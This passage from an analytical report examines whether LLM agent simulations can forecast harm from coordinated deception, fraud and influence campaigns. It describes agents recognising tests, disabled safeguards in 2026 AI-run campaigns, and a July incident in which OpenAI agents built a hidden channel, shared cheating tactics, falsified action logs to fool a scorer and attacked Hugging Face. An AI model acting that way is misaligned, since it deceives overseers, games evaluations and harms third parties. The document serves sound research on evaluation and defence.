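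Comparisons within one simulation are safer to rely on than its absolute percentages. When the same fraudsters couldn't share information in private, they cheated only 17% of users, less than half the share they cheated when they could. If the simulated users are three times as gullible as real ones, both percentages are too high, but the private channel may still more than double the number of victims.

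### How researchers check their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies that use interacting LLM agents to represent human behaviour. They judge such work by its "operational validity", meaning whether a simulation's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. For example, a simulated fraud ring could be accurate enough to reveal a gap in a bank's defences but far too inaccurate to estimate the bank's losses.

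The review separates subjective checks from objective ones. In a subjective check, judges say whether the agents' behaviour is believable, or researchers note that it resembles a familiar social pattern. An objective check might statistically compare the simulation with human data. The review classifies 15 of the 35 studies as using only subjective checks. Sixteen compared their results with human data, and 12 of these used that comparison as a main check.

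Believability is an especially poor check in research on deception. A simulated victim can write natural messages and still hand over money ten times as often as a real person would, and judges who read the messages would have no reason to rate them as unrealistic.

A simulation can match real data without reproducing the causes behind it. Larooij and Törnberg point out that different individual behaviours can produce the same social pattern. A simulated rumour might spread as fast as a real one because the simulated users believed it, or because the ranking formula showed it to everyone. A warning label would probably work in the first case but fail in the second. The model may also be reproducing accounts of the real event from its training data.

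There is still a good case for using these simulations. Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that the main obstacles are tractable, for example by giving models richer context and training them on social science data. They consider simulations already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, which include most experiments on joint deception. Often no other experiment is possible, because exposing unsuspecting people to a fraud ring would be unethical. However, much of their case rests on comparisons between models and human research subjects. A model could accurately imitate people who answer questionnaires alone and still misrepresent how people influence each other in a network, such as through chains of reposts.

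### Agents that know they are in a test

Simulated agents are probably most realistic when someone instructs them to deceive. In September 2026 the New York Times reported on influence campaigns run by AI agents, in a story The Indian Express also ran as *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*. The operators used open models, which anyone can download and modify, and in most cases had turned off the safeguards against creating fake accounts or manipulating discussions. Researchers do much the same when they tell an open model to run a covert campaign. But a real operator may spend months improving the prompts, so a simulation is more likely to understate than overstate what such agents can do.

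It is much harder to learn whether agents would deceive without being asked, because they may behave differently when they recognise a test. Agents can pay close attention to how they are tested. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI in July 2026, agents used a published paper to infer how the automated scorer might judge them. They believed it would read the records of their actions, so they put a lot of work into making cheating look legitimate, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check.

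Suppose agents recognise a test in 90% of runs and then behave honestly, but deceive in 20% of the rest. Researchers would record a deception rate of 2%. If the same agents never suspected a test after deployment, the rate would be 20%. Researchers couldn't correct their figure without knowing how often the agents had recognised the test.

Models that recognise a test don't always behave better. Some models in LieCraft defected far more often in the fantasy story, which was more obviously a game. The agents at OpenAI knew they were in an evaluation, yet hundreds of them attacked a real company. So the size and direction of the error are both unknown.

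A researcher could get some idea of whether agents behave differently when they recognise a test by changing how artificial the test looks. She might run the same market once with sellers called Agent 1 and Agent 2 and a round counter, and once with ordinary company names, invoices and irregular delays. If the agents deceive equally often in both versions, it is less likely that recognising the test affects how often they deceive. Searching their reasoning for words such as "test" would be easier, but an agent may recognise a test without writing that down.

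### Simulated users and real people

In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested how well three small open models reproduce individual users. They gave the models up to 29 of a person's past replies on social media or a news site, along with the posts or articles the person was answering, and had them predict the person's next reply. The test covered 650 users in each of three languages.

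The researchers measured the difference in meaning between the predicted and real replies on a scale from 0 to 2, where 0 is a perfect match. The average in English was about 0.42, and further training on other users' replies lowered it to about 0.40. In one published example near these averages, with a distance of 0.39, a politician's critic had written "You are in way over your head" and the model predicted "He's a puppet". The prediction was hostile, like the real reply, but made a different criticism.

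Predictions were worst in Luxembourgish, with a distance of about 0.58. There, training made the replies more realistic in length but moved their meaning further from that of the real comments. This is another reason to distrust believability as a sign of accurate prediction.

Models made better predictions from a user's past replies than from a written description of the user. Most of the experiments on group deception used written descriptions, some of which described invented people.

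The test is harder than it needs to be, because a simulation only has to get the overall response right. Nobody could predict every reply exactly, since a person's mood and the day's news also affect what they write, but individual errors might average out. They won't if the simulated users all err in the same direction, which is quite likely when the users share a model. Newer, larger models may do better than the small ones that Schwager and colleagues tested, but predicting replies better still wouldn't show what readers believe. The test also leaves out everyone who read a post without replying.

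Experiments with real people provide more direct evidence that AI can persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A *Scaling Laws* interview with the psychologist David Rand (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026) discusses research showing that conversations with AI can shift voters' preferences between candidates. These results suggest that people could also fall for some of the deception that works on simulated victims.

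These findings apply better to the private chats in the fraud study than to simulated feeds. A persuasive chatbot, like a fraudster in those chats, can answer a person's doubts one by one, whereas a user scrolling through a feed may look at a post for only a second. IO Factory's formula changes a simulated user's belief after a single exposure, and we can't tell from evidence about long conversations whether that is realistic.

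Successful persuasion by one AI system also does not show what a group adds. A simple experiment with volunteers could test this. One set of people would see a claim from a single account, another would see it from three apparently unrelated accounts, and a third would see the same three accounts with a note that one operator runs them all. Comparing the first two sets would show how much more persuasive the claim becomes with the additional accounts. If the note removed most of that advantage, it would suggest that the additional accounts persuaded people mainly because they seemed independent. The researchers would have to use harmless claims and tell everyone the truth afterwards.

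### A crowded platform

Deceivers make up a large share of most simulated societies. They were 9% of the agents in IO Factory and the main fraud experiments, 10% in the misinformation experiments and 20% in Orlando and colleagues' campaign. In 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese network of about 200,000 fake accounts. On a platform with 500 million users, that would be 0.04%, less than a two-hundredth of the share in IO Factory. According to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, only about 200 of those accounts posted about the energy use of AI data centres, the topic that drew attention to the network.

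An operator can get closer to the simulated share by choosing a small target. In a town's online forum with 300 active members, 33 fake accounts would be 10% of the total. The simulations are therefore better models of a local forum or a product's review page than of a national debate, where a campaign competes for attention with millions of people.

Simulated deceivers also start with working accounts. IntelEye, an Israeli company behind one of the campaigns in the New York Times story, said it had bought 10,000 accounts but only about 1,000 were operational, according to The Jerusalem Post's report on the same investigation (2026). A simulation that treated all 10,000 as working would give the company about ten times as many accounts as it could use. When most purchased accounts fail, an operator's skill at getting new ones may matter more than how well its agents plan together.

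Other omissions make the simulations understate the risk. In reality, a false story can reach people through channels outside the platform where it was posted, which simulations usually leave out. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a candidate for the US Senate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* argues that a chatbot can make such a story more credible than a social media post could. *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move* (Mako, 2026) adds that Russian networks have published millions of low-quality articles for AI developers to collect as training data. Someone who never sees the fake accounts might get the claim from an AI assistant, with no sign of who started it.

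A researcher could add such a channel to a simulation without much difficulty. Some simulated users would ask a chatbot about what they had read, and the chatbot would search the platform's posts before answering. The campaign would then have two audiences, the users and the chatbot. Its best strategy might change, because a hundred differently worded posts could affect the chatbot's answer even if no user read them.

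### Likes, beliefs and votes

Counting what a campaign produces is easier than finding out whether it influenced anyone. DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, cautions that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." She describes six fake networks that Twitter linked to China and Iran before the 2022 US elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes.

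Audience engagement offers an easy check on simulations. In Orlando and colleagues' experiment, ordinary agents re-shared each campaign post about once on average. Most posts could still have received no re-shares, because a few very popular ones could account for the whole average. The researchers could publish the full distribution to show whether this happened. If nearly every post by simulated deceivers gets a reaction, the simulated users are paying far more attention than the real audience did in 2022.

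Fake accounts like one another's posts, so a campaign can look popular without reaching any outsiders. Some simulations avoid this problem by counting only the reactions of ordinary agents. But even genuine engagement may be a poor measure of harm, because a person may share a post because it is funny or reply to it because it is wrong.

The fraud study has the best measure of harm, because a payment to a fraudster is itself a loss. For political campaigns, the harm would be a changed vote or opinion, and evidence of that is limited. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains an open question. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro argued in a talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025) that people often overstate the impact of such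 campaigns and that there is little evidence of major effects.

Little evidence of an effect doesn't rule one out. A campaign that changed one vote in a thousand could decide a close election, and no survey of ordinary size would detect it. Shapiro also gave his talk before the agent-run campaigns of 2026 came to light. Still, anyone who claims that a simulated shift in belief forecasts a real one has to explain why there is so little evidence that earlier campaigns had an effect.

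A campaign can also do harm without persuading anyone of its claims. When X announced its findings, some politicians spoke as though 200,000 Chinese accounts had manufactured the opposition to data centres. DiResta points out that Americans have real concerns about electricity prices and water, and warns against using foreign involvement as an excuse to dismiss them. Such suspicion hurts honest people, as it hurt the honest blender reviewers. IO Factory would not count a campaign as successful if its only effect was to make citizens stop believing one another. To measure this harm, researchers could ask simulated users how much they trust posts by honest strangers before and after they learn that fake accounts are present.

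### The agent-run campaigns of 2026

The New York Times reported that US officials and security researchers attributed the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups, and two others to private companies in Israel. Hundreds of agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. US officials said this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage, from creating the accounts to coordinating their messages.

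This agrees well with what the simulations suggested about capability. In IO Factory, agents carried out a complete campaign on a simulated platform, and operators have now used agents to do the same on real platforms. People gave the instructions in both cases, so neither shows that agents would start such a campaign themselves.

The campaigns provide much less evidence about harm. The New York Times described them as crude, although they worried officials ahead of the midterm elections. The Iranian accounts had nearly 80,000 followers, and their agents posed as ordinary Americans in major cities and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. If those followers were real people, the agents had achieved infiltration, the most effective tactic in Menczer's simulations. But a follower may be another fake account or someone who never reads the posts, and nobody has published an estimate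 of how many followers changed their minds.

IntelEye's campaign is even harder to interpret. A US official said its agents posted both for and against the Israeli prime minister, which would be an unlikely way to try to change an election result. The company says it was doing defensive research into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models. According to The Jerusalem Post, one of its founders also said that the agents' comments, which were meant to boost engagement, were not very successful. That is at least a reported outcome, but the company has a reason to play down its influence.

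In documented influence campaigns, operators have mainly used AI to produce more material faster, according to *Cheap Tricks*, a report by the network-analysis company Graphika (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025). Sadek and Fulde-Hardy write that researchers had expected campaigns to become more sophisticated when tools for generating text and images became widely available. An operator who can make a thousand mediocre posts for the price of one good one may have little reason to pay for quality. Researchers who simulate agents carefully refining a joint story could be making the same mistake, by studying the most interesting campaign an operator could run instead of the cheapest.

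### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

A striking recent case of unprompted coordination occurred at OpenAI in July. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, examined the incident at OpenAI's invitation. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. The agents began to share ways of cheating, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

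The agents certainly coordinated. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. This also fits Ren and colleagues' definition of collusion fairly well, since the agents broke the designers' rules together, for their own benefit and at another company's expense.

It is less clear whether this was coordinated deception. The agents worked together on ways to falsify the records of their actions, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained false entries. But all the falsifications the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests. The agents meant to deceive an automated scorer that would read the records, but no such scorer was running. So the agents prepared a joint deception, but the falsified records misled nobody.

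The agents don't seem to have been trying to fool people either. In the cases METR examined, whenever agents reasoned about tampering with the records, their stated aim was to trick the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". His example of the most severe cases involves deception by a single agent, which submitted a malicious software change with a misleading description.

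The distinction has limited importance for safety, because a falsified record would mislead a human reader just as well as an automated one, whatever its author intended. The investigators had to rely on AI to search most of the material, and they warn that they may have missed more sophisticated falsification. Their inquiry covered only a few days and left out later events.

The incident also shows a limit of simulated societies that better personas wouldn't fix. Researchers normally decide whether agents get a private channel, then compare runs with and without one. The agents at OpenAI had no such channel and made one out of something meant for another purpose. Agents in a simulation with a fixed list of actions, such as liking, posting and following, can't create a channel that way, so a lack of hidden communication there is no evidence that real agents would avoid it.

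Game theory explains the agents' communication better than their risk-taking. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all, and this common interest makes cheap talk believable. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have let others take the risks, and some agents took them anyway. Their sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked, because the recruiters often approached agents that had little budget left for their own tasks. Training may also have given the agents a habit of helping, which the payoffs would not include.

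### Simulations in a risk report

Developers have started using group simulations to assess their models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists collusion as one of seven areas of risk. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk, and reports that none of the recent models it assessed crossed a red line.

A simulation works reasonably well as an early warning. If agents readily work together to deceive simulated users, the developer has a reason to investigate, even if the exact rate means little. The developer could then test the model with other victims, find out what the agents did, and decide which safeguards to add.

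Passing a simulated test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because the result depends on who the simulated victims are. In the fraud study, the same fraudster model cheated 11% of one simulated population and 1% of another, so with a 5% threshold it would fail in the first and pass in the second. A developer could test only the more sceptical population and report that the model is safe, perhaps without realising that the choice of population decided the result. A report should therefore give results for several populations and judge the model by the worst one, because a fraudster will look for the easiest victims.

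### Forecasts that could fail

So far, researchers have mostly compared simulations with events that had already happened. A stronger test would make them predict events that haven't, or whose results they can't see. It could work like this:

1. A platform that has removed a fake network gives researchers a description of how the network started: the number of accounts, their followers, the topic, the language and the tactics. It holds back what happened next.
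2. The researchers build a simulation from this description, run it many times and publish their forecasts with probabilities attached.
3. The platform releases the results, and someone outside the team scores the forecasts.

The campaign should be more recent than the training data of every model in the simulation. Otherwise a model might reproduce the campaign from news reports in its training data, the problem Larooij and Törnberg raise about simulated historical events.

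The forecasts should be about outcomes the platform can observe, such as the share of posts that get no reaction from outside the network, the number of real users who reply, or how long the accounts last before removal. Nobody can check a forecast about changed opinions without a survey, and by the time a platform announces a campaign, it is too late to ask people what they believed before it.

A simulation also has to predict better than a simpler method. Suppose forecasters consider 20 campaigns, two of which turn out to reach a large outside audience. Someone who knows only that about one campaign in ten does so could give each a 10% chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the campaign reached a large audience, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

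| Forecaster | Forecast for the two that succeeded | Forecast for the other 18 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past average | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Simulation A | 70% | 20% | 0.045 |
| Simulation B | 90% | 50% | 0.23 |

Both simulations identify the right two campaigns. Simulation A's error score is half that of the past average, but simulation B does far worse than running no simulation because it predicts that half of the failed campaigns would succeed. Simulation B could still help a platform decide which networks to investigate first, but its estimate of the total harm would be badly wrong.

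Testing only the ranking of campaigns takes fewer assumptions. Researchers could forecast which of two campaigns will get more replies per post from real users. If they did this for 20 separate pairs and got 15 right, the chance of doing at least that well by guessing would be about 2%. The two campaigns in each pair should be similar in size and topic, or a forecaster could succeed by picking the larger one each time.

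The main obstacle is getting data on real operations. Between 2019 and 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of networks that platforms had removed, often using data the platforms shared. DiResta describes how this cooperation collapsed under political pressure, and says that X has revealed little about what its 200,000 accounts did. There are other sources. Mako reports that a quarter of the foreign disinformation operations that the EU's diplomatic service detected in 2025 involved AI tools. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studies a Russia-linked propaganda site that adopted generative AI. Researchers could compare the site before and after the adoption, and check whether a simulation predicts the direction of the change.

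Documented campaigns are also only the ones that somebody caught. If skilled groups escape detection, a simulation could pass the test by predicting only the failures of clumsy ones. Experiments could fill part of this gap. Volunteers would agree to use a small test network for a few weeks, knowing that some accounts might be deceptive but not which ones. Researchers would forecast how many volunteers each group of agents would mislead, then ask the volunteers what they believed. The warning would make volunteers more suspicious than ordinary users, so the experiment would probably understate the harm, but it would include skilled deceivers and measure real beliefs.

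### From finding failures to forecasting harm

Some uses of simulations need only one or two of the four premises, while a forecast of harm needs them all:

| Use | What has to be true | Present support |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ways in which groups can deceive | Real agents could do the same at least once | Good for instructed agents |
| Testing a detector before launch | Simulated deceivers leave traces like those of real ones | Partial, since real operators adapt |
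| Ranking tactics or defences | Errors affect both sides of the comparison about equally | Weak unless the ranking holds across several models and networks |
| Estimating how often agents deceive together unprompted | Agents act as they would after deployment, with prompts like those that companies use | Very weak |
| Forecasting how many people will suffer harm | All four premises, with a known margin of error | None from a forecast fixed in advance, as far as the published studies show |

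A simulation needs to match reality least when it is used to find possible failures, because one example is enough. If two simulated sellers discover that they can signal prices through their delivery times, a regulator can start checking delivery times in real markets, regardless of how often the sellers did it or whether the simulated buyers were realistic. If the regulator finds nothing, it has lost only the effort spent checking.

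Readers are most likely to trust a simulation too much when it ranks defences. Its errors cancel only if they affect both defences equally, and they may not. The simulated users in the misinformation study may have obeyed the warning labels more readily than real people would, while a ban works the same way on people and models. If so, a simulation comparing the two would make labels look better than they are. Before replacing its bans with labels because of such a result, a platform could show the labels to a few thousand real users and measure how many still shared the posts.
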